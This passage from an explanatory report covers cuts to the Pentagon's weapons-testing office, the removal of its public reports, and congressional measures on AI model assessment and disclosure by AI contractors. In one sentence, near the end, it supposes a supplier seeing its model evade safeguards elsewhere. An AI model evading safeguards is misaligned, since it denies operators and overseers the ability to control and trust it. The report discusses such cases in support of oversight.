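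In February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a quicker route for buying weapons. Its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

GAO identified a higher risk but did not confirm any case in which troops received a faulty system because of the cuts. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because GAO's concern is that shortfalls will go undocumented, and a smaller office will document fewer of them. However, most of the evidence of harm comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. A better measure would be the number of serious faults the office found per programme before and after the cuts.

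The $300 million a year that the order saves is about 0.03 per cent of the $1.15 trillion defence budget that the House authorised for fiscal 2027. Preventing one bad purchase of that size each year would save as much as the order does. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it. The order also does not show how the department calculated the $300 million.

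Outsiders now find it harder to check the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they argue that the law requires an unclassified version of each report.

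### What Congress has required

The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) is the main provision for AI. It puts the head of the CDAO in charge of a team that must write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and "compliance with ethical principles", and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

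| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

A supplier that released a model every three months could produce eight between the act and the last deadline. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and left important terms undefined. They also question the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool with 60 users would not, no matter how dangerous its mistakes were. A rule based on the harm an error could do would suit weapons and targeting better than a count of users.

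In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would set disclosure rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of learning that the problem was significant. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

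These reports would help a force decide when to retest or withdraw a model, especially if the supplier had seen it evade safeguards elsewhere. But suppliers would be reporting on their own models, and smaller companies, perhaps including the maker of the brigade's drone, would be exempt.

The fiscal 2027 defence act may go further. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). At that stage, the House and Senate texts differed on autonomous weapons. The House text would have given the department a year to update its policy, including procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force. The Senate text contained much more detailed rules.

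*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December, when it was still a bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, two of the matters that GAO and the August letter had raised. Other sections cover an alternative test pathway for designated programmes, a national test repository and regional test hubs. In the earlier House version, the repository was to list laboratories, ranges and other facilities. GAO had instead raised the need for a government store of the test data itself, so that testers would not lose access again when a contract ends.
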